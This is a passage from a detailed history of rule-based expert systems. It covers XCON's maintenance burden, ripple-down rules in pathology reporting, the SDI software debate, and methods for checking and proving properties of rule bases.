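The demonstration version of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had about 750 rules, because handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could not list these situations in advance, but they recognised what was missing when R1 got an order wrong. Discussing each mistake produced one rule to correct it and several more for related cases that the expert then remembered.

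This growth left the program untidy. Some groups of rules could have been replaced by a single general rule, others were redundant, and two subtasks ran as LISP routines because the experts had wrongly insisted that they had supplied all the relevant knowledge. In 1980 McDermott's group spent about four person-months rewriting R1 in OPS5, a new version of its rule language. The rewritten program could do more with only about 500 rules. The group dropped about 100 rules that had tested whether a subtask was finished and about 50 that looked up component data, and eliminated about 150 others by merging and simplifying.

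McDermott concluded that a program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, but that this is likely to make the knowledge base "convoluted" and harder for maintainers to understand. Rewriting it with a fuller understanding restores some clarity. He thought R1 would probably need more than one such rewrite.

The rule base immediately began growing again. Factories wanted to start assembling incomplete orders while they asked the customer about the missing parts, so R1 needed about 50 more rules to configure an order both with and without additions. Another 100 rules handled special requirements from individual customers, 100 handled floor plans for the machine room, and 100 filled gaps revealed by the problem reports.

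XCON had roughly 2,000 rules in 1982 and about 3,300 by November 1983, along with 5,500 component descriptions, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which draws on *R1 Revisited*, a 1984 account by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. Polit's figure of 2,500 rules, from a 1983 talk, falls between those two totals. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) puts the total at 6,200. The last column of the table counts the pairs of rules that could in principle affect each other.

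| Date | Rules | Stage | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration on simple VAX-11/780 orders | 31,000 |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing on real orders | 281,000 |
| June 1980 | 500 | After the rewrite | 125,000 |
| December 1980 | 850 | Second VAX model, customers' special requirements, floor plans | 361,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All Digital systems sold in significant volume | 5.4 million |
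| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor | 19.2 million |

Soloway and colleagues also report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 rules a week. The number of edits was higher if engineers changed some rules more than once. The rule base had grown about 25-fold since the demonstration, while the number of pairs of rules had grown more than 600-fold. Each year, about three-quarters of these pairs, some 14.4 million, included at least one changed rule.

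Most of these pairs were surely harmless, because R1's rules were grouped by subtask and rules for different subtasks rarely compete on the same cycle. If the 6,200 rules had formed 62 equal groups that never affected one another, only 306,900 pairs would remain. But each subtask starts from what earlier subtasks left in working memory, so a change in one group can still affect another. An engineer has to understand both rules in a pair to be sure that it is harmless.

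Digital needed specially trained people to maintain XCON. With much help from Carnegie Mellon, the maintenance group took about a year to take over the system, which by then had about 1,000 rules. When Digital added XSEL, a related program that helped salespeople choose components, the XCON group had no time to maintain it, so Digital had to train others. It later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, meant to train people to support such systems rather than do research. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

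### Why the configurations stayed good while changes got harder

Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance in 1987 as satisfactory but say the system was increasingly difficult to change. Both were possible because any one order uses only part of the rule base. When a configuration came out wrong, someone reported it and an engineer repaired that case. As long as the repairs kept up with the reports, customers received good configurations, even if each repair took more work than the last.

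The easiest way to repair R1 also obscured the program the most. R1 relied heavily on a policy of preferring the more specific of two matching rules, the one that used all of the other's data and more. If a general rule mishandled a certain module, an engineer could therefore leave that rule unchanged and add a second one with an extra condition. The new rule took effect immediately, but a reader could no longer tell from the general rule alone what R1 would do with every module it mentioned, and had to find all the exceptions. Ripple-down rules later made this practice systematic by confining each correction to its context.

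McDermott thought adding knowledge to R1 was straightforward because a rule that applies "should and will fire". He allowed one exception in brackets, when a more specific rule fires first and changes the situation so that the general rule no longer applies. The pump room's oil rule blocked the rule for shutting down the pump in this way.

The special-case policy also made edits that looked harmless risky. In an invented example, a general rule places any module in the next free slot, and a special rule places terminal interfaces beside their panel. The general rule matches two items in working memory, the subtask and the module. The special rule matches those two and the panel, so the policy prefers it. An engineer then improves the general rule by making it also check the load on the backplane. Each rule now matches an item that the other doesn't, so the policy no longer prefers either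 one, and the engine falls back on its other policies. Terminal interfaces may then end up in the wrong slots, although nobody has changed the rule about them.

R1's first version had used the same policy to control the order of work. Each subtask had a rule that recognised when the subtask was finished. This rule was a more general version of the subtask's other rules, so it fired only after all of them had fired. The instruction to finish one subtask before moving on was not written anywhere in the program, and a maintainer could work it out only by comparing the conditions of a group of rules.

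McDermott's group used another technique to handle customers' special requirements. They left the basic configuration rules almost untouched and added rules that recognised when a requirement was relevant, changed working memory to satisfy it, and let R1 continue. McDermott rightly took this as evidence that rule-based programs can be extended to meet requirements nobody planned for. But someone who read only the basic rules could not tell that the added rules might have changed the facts the basic rules depended on.

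By then R1's developers had controlled its behaviour through explicit subtasks, the number of conditions in a rule, and changes made from outside. The Digital maintainers who joined them had anywhere from almost no programming experience to a great deal, and OPS5 did not require a common style. Nothing in a rule showed whether its author meant it to start a subtask, make a choice or override another rule. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) draws on the XCON assessment and describes this as a major difficulty with large rule bases. A rule is hard to understand and modify when its purpose is unclear.

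### RIME and what it took away from rule writers

In response, Digital began to rewrite XCON in RIME, a new rule-based language whose name stood for "R1's implicit made explicit". RIME gave rule writers a fixed way to organise their rules. It divided configuration into separate areas of work, prescribed a cycle of steps for each, and gave every rule a stated place in that cycle. The steps were to propose possible actions, discard the unsuitable ones, choose one, carry it out, and check whether the goal had been reached.

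In the pump room example, the original oil rule both proposed an action and settled the choice. If those jobs were separated in this way, one rule would propose shutting the pump down, another would propose topping up the oil, and a third would require a hot pump to be shut down before anyone adds oil. An engineer adding the oil rule would then know to check the rules for choosing between actions.

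Rule writers lost some freedom in return. They could no longer write a single rule that recognised a situation and dealt with it in whatever way was convenient, or rely on the number of conditions in each rule to determine which of two actions the program took. A decision that had taken one rule might now take several. Digital also had to rework a program that its factories were using every day. But separate areas of work let each maintainer specialise, which helped because no one person could master all the product knowledge.

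Soloway and colleagues assessed whether RIME could make XCON easier to maintain. The RIME version was still unfinished in 1987, so it had no long history of routine changes. The assessment could therefore establish whether RIME removed known causes of trouble, but not whether engineers would make changes faster or whether fewer old orders would go wrong afterwards. To find that out, Digital would have had to track the two versions through comparable product changes and record the hours spent and the errors introduced. Bachant, one of the assessors, had worked on RIME, so the assessment was not independent.

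Yen and colleagues took a similar approach in their experimental system, CLASP. Each rule calls a named operation, such as displaying the status of a car, and separate methods define how to carry it out in different circumstances. The programmer writes a policy beside each operation for how the engine should choose among the methods that apply. For a car's warning lights, the policy can be to run all the most specific methods, so that a warning about low tyre pressure does not hide one about low brake fluid. The paper demonstrates this on small examples, not on a rule base of XCON's size.

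### PROSE and rules that only add constraints

AT&T Network Systems faced much the same problem with telephone equipment. Its engineers knew about XCON's upkeep and chose a different representation for their own system, PROSE. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE and cites the effort of keeping XCON's rules current, consistent and valid as the most serious drawback of production rules. It also reports that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's.

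The first product PROSE configured, a switching system for digital telephone signals, had perhaps 100,000 or more possible configurations, and a full installation could cost over a million dollars. PROSE's builders described the product's parts in C-Classic. Levesque and Brachman had analysed how much computation reasoning takes in languages of this kind. A C-Classic description specifies what a shelf of equipment may contain, and rules attached to it add further limits. When the system recognises that a piece of equipment fits a description, it fires every rule attached to that description, so nobody has to predict which rule will be chosen.

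One shelf has seven slots, shared between packs that handle lines and packs that monitor signals. Two of its rules are:

- line packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs
- line packs = (lines ÷ 28) − common packs

Suppose a customer asks for 224 lines, one common pack and one monitoring pack. The second rule requires 224 ÷ 28 − 1 = 7 line packs, but the first allows only six. PROSE reports the contradiction and lets the customer decide which requirement to give up. It would find the same contradiction if the rules fired in the opposite order, because each rule only adds a limit. If a user withdraws a choice, the system also withdraws whatever followed from it.

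C-Classic similarly helps the engineers by checking the descriptions against one another when they load an edited knowledge base. It flags many contradictions before any customer places an order. Wright and colleagues compare this to a programming language that catches misused data types before a program runs. C-Classic doesn't catch a wrong number that is consistent with everything else, so product experts also read the descriptions with the developers. The experts can usually follow them with a little help.

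Soon after PROSE's first release, AT&T made sweeping changes to the switching system. The developers updated the knowledge base without changing the surrounding layers of software, and the pricing, engineering and customer-service programs all received the new information at once. This is good evidence that PROSE could handle a large change, but Wright and colleagues don't report how many hours the update took or compare PROSE's upkeep with that of a rule-based version.

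C-Classic achieves this partly by limiting what can be expressed in it. It has no general way to express "or" or "not", a restriction meant partly to keep reasoning fast. The PROSE team found the language adequate, but only after adding some hand-written test functions. The knowledge base made up only 15% of the code for the first product. The rest was conventional code, which handled tasks such as searching for the configuration with the fewest equipment frames. PROSE's builders moved much of the sequencing out of the knowledge base and into ordinary procedures, where programmers expect to find it.

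### Would any large program have aged this way?

Much of the work of maintaining XCON came from changes in Digital's catalogue. A program in any language would have needed new information about every new disk drive, and Wright and colleagues stress that developers of configurators do not control the pace of change. Heavy maintenance was also common elsewhere, taking up half of all programming and analysis effort in a 1981 survey of American businesses. Digital's earlier attempts to build a conventional configuration program had failed, and McDermott doubted that anyone could have built an equivalent of R1 with traditional tools in anything like the time he took.

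But some of the difficulty was specific to rules. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, lists the complaints of programmers working on large rule-based applications. Rules become active when they shouldn't, they run in an unpredictable or wrong order, and the program's behaviour is awkward to change. The report traces all of these problems to how rule languages control execution and how well programmers understand and direct that control. Conventional programs also become tangled, but a maintainer can at least see from a call in the code which routine runs next. In R1, which rule ran next could depend on how many conditions two separate rules contained.

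Digital's choice of remedy supports the same diagnosis. The company spent years on a language that reorganised control, which would have been an odd choice if size or the pace of product change had been the whole problem. Most plausibly, the catalogue determined how many changes XCON needed, and the program's hidden control made each change harder than necessary.

The size of the extra expense is unknown. PROSE is the closest comparison, but it was newer and handled different products, and its builders could learn from Digital's experience. Few other systems in the 1980s could have helped settle the question. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) describe a system that turned astronomers' observing proposals into detailed parameters for scheduling the telescope. They call it one of very few rule-based expert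 systems that had ever gone into operation.

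## Ripple-down rules, which confine each correction

GARVAN-ES1 was another of the few rule-based systems to go into operation. From 1984 the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney used it to add clinical comments to thyroid test reports, so that family doctors received an interpretation along with the hormone levels. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) cites a 1986 count that put it among the first four medical expert systems in routine use. GARVAN-ES1 interpreted about six thousand reports a year and, like XCON, kept changing while in use. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (Gaines and Compton) reports that the system grew to about 650 rules covering sixty diagnoses and became difficult to maintain.

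*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989) illustrates the difficulty. This rule base uses the same attribute names as GARVAN-ES1's patient records and is probably a version of that program. Rule 21200 recognises patients who are taking too much replacement hormone. It contains 19 tests in nested brackets, and three of them all check whether the patient is on thyroxine. Several others refer to the conclusions of earlier rules, which a reader has to look up. Rule 11400 appears twice, with identical conditions and comments but different class numbers. Five neighbouring rules carry the note "possibly wrong see ken". The listing doesn't record how the rules reached this state, but engineers who repair mistakes by adding one more condition to an existing rule would end up with something like rule 21200.

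Compton and Jansen examined the problems of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, which they attributed to the way experts explain their decisions. In their account, experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and the justification varies with the context. Asked why an animal is a frog and not a leopard, most people would mention that it croaks. Toads croak too, so if the alternative were a toad, they would have to mention something else, such as the length of its back legs. Both answers are accurate in context, but problems arise when a knowledge engineer stores one as a general rule about frogs. Compton and Jansen therefore proposed ripple-down rules, which store each justification beside the conclusion it was meant to correct.

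### A correction, step by step

A ripple-down rule base is a tree. Each rule has conditions, a conclusion and up to two links, one to an exception and one to an alternative. The basic version works like this:

1. Start at a default rule that is always true, such as "no thyroid disorder".
2. If a rule's conditions hold, note its conclusion and go to its exception. If they fail, go to its alternative.
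3. When there is no further link to follow, give the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions held.
4. If the expert rejects that conclusion, write a new rule with the right one and attach it where the search ended. As *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) specifies, it becomes an exception if the last rule tested was true, and an alternative if that rule was false.
5. Give the new rule conditions that are true of the new case and false of the case stored with the rule that gave the wrong answer. Store the new case with the new rule.

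The stored cases are known as cornerstone cases. In the purer versions of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

The table shows three of the real cases that Gaines and Compton give from the Garvan data, with the relevant attributes. T3 and FTI measure thyroid hormone, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland.

| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | both low | both low | both low |
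| TSH | normal | high | high |
| TSH marked as borderline high | no | no | yes |
| Sick (has another illness) | yes | no | yes |
| Ovulatory | no | yes | no |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 |

Rule 2.32, named after case 2 and its diagnosis, concludes 32 when T3 and FTI are both low. In *Thyroid Hormone Rules*, 32 is the code for low hormone levels caused by another illness rather than by the thyroid. Case 25 also has low T3 and FTI, but the correct diagnosis is 11. The correction is rule 25.11, an exception to rule 2.32. Its only condition is that TSH is high, which is true of case 25 but not of case 2.

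In case 41, rule 2.32 and its exception both hold, so the system gives diagnosis 11, but the expert wants 15. The expert must find a difference between case 41 and case 25. Gaines and Compton list three relevant ones: only patient 41 is sick, only patient 25 is ovulatory, and only patient 41 has a borderline TSH. The expert could use any or all of them, and chose the illness. Rule 41.15, an exception to rule 25.11, concludes 15 if the patient is sick. Case 25 keeps its diagnosis because that patient isn't sick. The patient in case 2 is sick, but her TSH is normal, so the search never reaches the new rule and her diagnosis doesn't change either.

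Later, case 79 had low T3 and FTI but no TSH result. Rule 25.11 did not apply, so the system kept diagnosis 32, which was wrong. This time the expert attached the new rule as an alternative to rule 25.11 and only had to distinguish case 79 from case 2.

### What a correction can and cannot disturb

A new rule can change the conclusion only for cases that would otherwise get their conclusion from one particular rule. For example, rule 41.15 can affect only patients who used to fall under rule 25.11. Davis and King had asked whether a system could warn of a new rule's side effects, and a ripple-down system can at least show exactly where they could occur. Its cornerstone check also ensures that the new rule does not change the answer for the stored case.

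The structure also makes some mistakes easier to notice. With ripple-down rules, the pump room engineer would have written the oil rule while looking at a particular hot pump with low oil, and would have seen that the new conclusion replaced an instruction to shut the pump down.

But the guarantee doesn't cover every earlier patient. Suppose that, before case 41, the laboratory had tested a sick woman with low T3, low FTI and high TSH, and diagnosis 11 was right for her. Her case would not have required a new rule, so the basic method would not have stored it. Rule 41.15 would now give her diagnosis 15, and a comparison with case 25 would not reveal the change. A laboratory can reduce this risk by keeping more cases. Gaines and Compton describe comparing the new case with all the earlier ones that fell under the rule. Distinguishing it from them may require several conditions, or a further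 rule that restores an old conclusion.

The guarantee also assumes that the attributes keep their meaning. *Thyroid Hormone Rules* marks every patient over 70 as sick. If a ripple-down system used the same definition and someone raised the age to 75, patients could take different paths wherever a rule tests for sickness. A rule also cannot separate two cases that have the same recorded features but different diagnoses until the expert adds a new attribute.

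The new rule may also be wrong for the next patient. The expert chose "sick" over "borderline TSH" based on two cases, and the system will repeat a bad choice until somebody notices. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* therefore aims for programs that detect when a case is beyond their competence and ask for help. One such method, which Richards describes, records the range of values in past cases for each conclusion and warns the pathologist when a new case falls outside it. Its developers needed extra knowledge to suppress pointless checks, such as checking the "ovulatory" attribute of a male patient.

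### Pathologists who wrote their own rules

Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, replacing its 650 complex rules with about 550 simpler ones. Gaines and Compton report that development sped up from about two rules a day to ten an hour. Part of the gain may have come from copying a working system that already contained the difficult medical decisions in some form.

PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, was a better test because its builders used the method from the start. It was the first ripple-down system in routine use, from about 1990. In nine months it acquired more than 950 rules, about five every working day, for thyroid tests, arterial blood gases and other groups of tests. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his ordinary duties and needed no programming skills, whereas XCON's maintainers needed long training.

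Glenn Edwards, a pathologist who worked on PEIRS, later ran Pacific Knowledge Systems, a Sydney company that sold a commercial successor called LabWizard. Skjei (2000), in *Promise versus practice of expert systems*, quotes him on the tension between what expert systems had promised and what they had achieved. But Richards reports estimates that by 2009 LabWizard had processed about 30 million patient reports and that 14 laboratories had built about 100 rule bases with it. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute on average, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. Compton, in *Ripple Down Rules*, mentions one laboratory that had built over 16,000 rules, more than twice XCON's total in 1987, although the laboratory may have divided them among several rule bases.

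In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues found from the company's logs of user activity that experts went on adding rules for years, and could add them very quickly regardless of the size or age of the rule base. This is the best evidence for the method, because XCON had become harder to change as it grew. It would be stronger if it came from an independent source, since Compton co-invented the method and the company that kept the logs was selling ripple-down rules.

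The logs show that corrections were quick, but they don't measure whether the advice was right. Experts who still add rules after several years may be extending a good system to new kinds of report or repairing one that keeps making mistakes. Some laboratories trusted LabWizard enough to check less of its work. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports that Clinipath Laboratories in Perth was automatically validating 70 to 95% of results in areas such as thyroid, lipid and hepatitis testing. Clinipath's chief executive expected the share to rise as the laboratory became more confident in the interpretations. Experts improve ripple-down rules when they disagree with an answer, so reviewing fewer reports gives them fewer chances to improve the system.

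Few controlled comparisons exist, partly because experts' time is expensive. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* called for an experiment on whether tools such as ripple-down rules are effective. In *A Simulation Framework for Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation*, Cao and Compton (2005) evaluated three variants of the method by simulating the mistakes that experts make. Their results can help a builder choose among the variants but don't show how any of them would compare with an ordinary rule base.

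### Repetition, order and the lack of an overview

The basic version gives only one conclusion per case, so it often needs the same knowledge in several places. In Richards's example, a rule base names five animals. If the expert later wants it to state the type of animal as well, each of the five rules needs an exception with a combined conclusion such as "frog, amphibian", which makes ten rules. PEIRS had this problem with reports that needed more than one comment.

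A later version, multiple classification ripple-down rules, follows every branch whose conditions hold and can return several conclusions. It handles the same animals and their types with eight rules. But several branches can lead to the same wrong conclusion, and the expert has to correct each one. Commercial systems let the expert write one correction, then copy it to the other branches automatically. Richards cites studies in which two or three corrections were usually enough to make a rule sufficiently precise, so she considers the repetition a minor problem in practice.

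The rules also depend on the order in which cases arrive. Suppose case 41 had come before case 25. The expert would have compared it with case 2. Since both patients were sick, the expert would have needed another difference, such as high TSH, and might have written "if TSH is high, conclude 15". Case 25 would then have received diagnosis 15, which the expert could have corrected with "if ovulatory, conclude 11". Both rule bases give the right answer for all three stored cases. But for a man of fifty with low T3, low FTI, high TSH and no other illness, the original rules give diagnosis 11 and the reordered ones give 15. Neither answer comes from a medical judgement about such a patient, and checking the cornerstone cases would not reveal the disagreement.

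It is also hard to get an overall view of the knowledge in the system. Read alone, rule 41.15 means that sick patients have diagnosis 15, which is false. The rule makes sense only at the end of its path, so an explanation has to include the conditions of the rules above it, along with any that failed on the way. This works well for a single patient, but finding everything the system would conclude from a high TSH requires searching the whole tree. Richards' own research addressed this by using formal concept analysis, a mathematical technique, to generate a hierarchy of concepts from the finished rules. Another project tried to derive causal models from ripple-down rules and often had to ask the expert for the causal links. Like MYCIN's rules, ripple-down rules leave out most of the medical reasons behind them.

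### Where the guarantee stops

Laboratory reports suit the method unusually well because each is a separate case and a pathologist can check the comment without knowing how the program works. In *Ripple down rules* (1992), Compton, Edwards and colleagues thought that medical expert systems had been most successful at interpreting laboratory data, though even there maintenance was a major problem. Others have used ripple-down rules outside pathology. Richards reports that the British online grocer Tesco.com used a system based on them to create hundreds of thousands of rules about its products.

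XCON's task was harder to divide into separate cases, because each step of a configuration depended on earlier ones. Compton writes that researchers have demonstrated ripple-down rules for configuration, but he claims commercial success only for classification. Some of the old difficulties returned when researchers let rules use the conclusions of other rules as conditions. In nested ripple-down rules, an expert can define a concept such as "mammal" in one tree and use it in others. This avoids repetition, but a change to one concept can alter the others that use it. Beydoun and Hoffmann, who developed the method, acknowledged that this made it difficult to keep the whole rule base consistent. Interactive ripple-down rules, which could prompt the user for missing information, did poorly in unpublished simulations. Richards reports a conjecture that this was because any new answer could send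 the case down a different path, which users found very hard to anticipate.

So the method is good evidence that a rule base need not become harder to correct just because it grows. For classification, at least, builders had a workable alternative to XCON's design. Users of ripple-down rules could correct one answer with little risk to the rest, but they gave up a compact, general statement of the system's knowledge and could not easily read the rule base as a whole. The risk to other answers also increased as the rules built more on one another.

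Gaines and Compton also had a program write ripple-down rules from past cases. It adds a condition to a rule only if the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If a tenth of all cases have a certain diagnosis and a rule picks out four cases that all have it, random selection would do as well with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. The program is fast, but it can use only the attributes already in the data, whereas an expert who cannot tell two cases apart can add a new attribute. The program also needs cases that somebody has already diagnosed, while experts who write rules by hand diagnose the cases as they go. Each correction they make stays confined, whereas retraining a model may change answers that nobody meant to change. Compton went on defending the manual approach for decades. *Compton publications* lists a 2021 book he wrote with Byeong Ho Kang, subtitled *The Alternative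 to Machine Learning*.

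## Expert systems in missile defence and the demand for proof

MYCIN's builders, Digital's engineers and the pathologists who wrote ripple-down rules all improved their systems by finding and correcting wrong answers. In 1983 the United States government began two programmes that could have given expert systems a part in decisions where such correction would be impossible, because a system might be used for its real purpose only once.

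DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing programme to develop machine intelligence for military use. Expert systems were one of the programme's main technologies, and its planned applications included driverless vehicles, battle management and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) grew out of a speech by President Reagan in March 1983 and aimed to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Its planners considered using AI in the software that would connect the sensors to the weapons and run the battle.

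According to Adams (1990), in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a missile defence system would have to deal with thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in the 30 minutes or so that a Soviet missile took to reach the United States. A 1983 study put the software at 10 million lines, and some later estimates exceeded 40 million. People would have almost no time to correct a mistake, and even less in Europe, because both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a protest against such uses of computers, criticises public debate for assuming that expert systems could play crucial roles in the decision to fire.

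Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published an early critique of Strategic Computing in 1984, and the magazine Computers and People printed their assessment in 1985. They argued that any computer system may act inappropriately in a situation its designers did not anticipate, and that AI does not remove this limit. They therefore opposed letting such systems make decisions with potentially devastating consequences. Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer turned critic, worried instead that expert systems isolate the experts from the unforeseen consequences of their decisions, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, drew on chess to warn about defence systems.

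### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a software engineer, had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. In June 1985 he resigned from the panel advising SDI on battle-management computing and submitted eight short essays explaining why. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that he thought nobody could build the battle-management software well enough to trust it, though he had no general objection to defence research.

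One essay deals with AI. Parnas had seen outstanding programs for problems that used to require human intelligence, but the best of them used ordinary scientific and engineering methods. He objected to the technique of asking experts for their rules of thumb and encoding the answers. Put together with his other essays, the argument runs as follows:

1. The rules that people supply turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate.
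2. When the builders find a case that the rules don't handle, they add another rule.
3. This usually produces a program whose behaviour is "poorly understood and hard to predict", so nobody knows when it will fail.
4. Nobody can test a missile defence under realistic conditions before an attack, or repair it during one, so its builders could not rely on finding the failures through use.

MYCIN supports the first step, since its physicians often could not justify the rules they followed. Parnas supported the third step by citing XCON, which he had seen described as a "maintenance nightmare". He also suspected that good conventional programmers could replace it with something better, but he gave no evidence, and Digital's earlier conventional attempts had failed. Ripple-down rules are a stronger objection to the third step, because their users added thousands of rules case by case and corrections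 stayed quick. But each correction began with a pathologist recognising a wrong comment, so ripple-down rules are not an objection to the fourth step.

SDI also lacked experts whom knowledge engineers could interview. Parnas asked whether anyone could look at missiles in flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys.

Most of Parnas's case applied to conventional software as well. He argued that programs become reliable because people keep repairing them in the field. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought expert systems would make the problem worse, because he trusted them even less than badly structured conventional programs.

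He also did not expect mathematical proof to replace testing. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed easily defined mathematical tasks. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

### What the defenders replied

Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, disagreed with Parnas partly about the goal. As Adams explains, Parnas took Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" literally, and so required very high confidence that the system would work. Cohen thought that any progress towards such a defence would be a major accomplishment. A system that only has to stop some missiles can tolerate some errors, but if every station runs the same faulty rule for recognising decoys, the error affects the whole defence.

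The panel favoured a loosely coordinated architecture in which groups of weapons could fight largely on their own. Each part would then be simpler, and engineers could learn more about the whole system by testing the parts. This is a sensible way to deal with interference between rules or modules, and it resembles what Digital was trying to do with RIME.

The panel proposed testing the system with large simulations of both the defence and the attack. Engineers could replace simulated components with real ones as these became available, and so find problems earlier than usual. SDI's managers set up a National Test Bed for this work in 1988. According to Adams, the two sides agreed that the test bed was needed and that the architecture should be settled before development.

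Simulation would have let an expert system's builders see wrong answers and correct them, as MYCIN's builders did with a library of old cases. But simulated decoys behave as their designers expect. If the people who write the rules and the people who write the simulator share a mistaken assumption about the enemy, the system will still pass the tests. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, by Jacky, notes that the United States never built the defence, so nobody found out how much such tests would have missed.

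### What a program can check in a rule base

Builders of expert systems could also reply by pointing to automatic checking, which Davis and King had noted is possible when rules share a uniform format. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on chemotherapy. The checker looks for conflicting and redundant rules, and for situations that need a result but have no rule to supply it.

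The checker first groups the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. It then lists every condition those rules mention, makes a table of all possible combinations of their values, and enters the rules that apply to each. The table below restates the original example for the drug cytoxan, and has eight rows because there are three conditions with two values each.

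| Blood counts allow an unreduced dose? | Chemotherapy cycle | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | First | Yes | 80 (76 as default) | No fault |
| No | First | Yes | 667 and 67, same dose | Redundancy |
| Yes | First | No | 76 as default | No fault |
| No | First | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | Later | Yes | 82 (76 as default) | No fault |
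| No | Later | Yes | 600 and 69, different doses | Conflict |
| Yes | Later | No | 76 as default | No fault |
| No | Later | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 doesn't conflict with rules 80 and 82, because ONCOCIN uses a default only when no ordinary rule applies. The conflict in the sixth row could matter to a patient. Both rules start from the smaller of the previous dose and 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface, but only rule 69 reduces that dose for low blood counts.

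An expert still has to judge the checker's results. Redundant rules do no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, which stops at the first rule that succeeds, but they cause trouble if someone later edits one and forgets the other. In a system with MYCIN's certainty factors, redundant rules count the same evidence twice. Some apparently missing rules concern impossible patients, such as the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1984) mention in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*. They also report that the checker found rules the cancer specialist had overlooked, and that both specialists and engineers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

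*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, another group's extension of the method for rule bases written in a Lockheed system. CHECK also finds circular chains of rules and conclusions that nothing uses. Its builders said the same algorithms would work for most rule-based systems.

These checks answer part of Parnas's complaint, since they find some inconsistent and incomplete rules before they cause a failure. But they compare the rules only with each other. If rule 80 gave ten times the right dose, the table would look the same. If kidney function should affect the dose and no rule mentions it, the table has no column for it and so shows no gap. The tables also grow quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million rows.

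A contradiction can also run through several rules without appearing in any two of them. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, gives an example in logical symbols, which might look like this in a missile defence:

- If an object is cold or tumbling, class it as debris.
- If an object is tumbling or heavy, class it as a warhead.
- If it is debris, hold fire.
- If it is a warhead, fire.

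A tumbling object leads the system both to fire and to hold fire. No two of these rules have the same conditions and opposite conclusions, so a program that compares rules in pairs finds nothing wrong. Kirstie Bellman and Donald Walter had a method that would catch this by collecting all the conditions that lead to each conclusion, then testing whether the system could ever reach two incompatible conclusions together. But the result depends on how the inference engine treats the rules, and Rushby complained that no existing checker came with a formal definition of "consistent" or "complete".

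### Rushby's two standards of competence

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, wrote his report for NASA, which was interested in expert systems to help airline pilots diagnose faults. He opened it by quoting Parnas's description of rule-based programs, and agreed that in many settings people should not use such software without compelling evidence that it works.

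Rushby mainly proposed separating two requirements. Desired competence is how well a system should perform, usually compared with human experts, and minimum competence is the worst performance allowed. In his view, MYCIN's ten test cases and R1's fifty had addressed the first, because they showed that a system could work well but not how often it worked badly.

An SRI program that planned how to load army equipment onto aircraft shows why the distinction helps. The best loading plan is hard to specify or recognise. But an aircraft dropping tanks by parachute must stay balanced at every stage of unloading, and a separate, simple program can check each plan for this by calculating the centre of gravity. The plans can therefore be safe even if the planner's reasoning is obscure.

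Better still, engineers might prove that a system can never break such a limit. Rushby demonstrates this on a textbook expert system for packing groceries. A bag holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones, and may break at 30 pounds. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2. With six products, testing every order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs. The proof only has to consider three rules. An empty bag is safe, so the question is whether any rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one:

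- The rule for large items can fill a bag to at most 6 × 4 = 24 pounds.
- The rule for medium items can fill a bag to at most 12 × 2 = 24 pounds.
- The rule for small items can add a fifteenth 2-pound item to a bag that already weighs 28 pounds, which brings it to 30.

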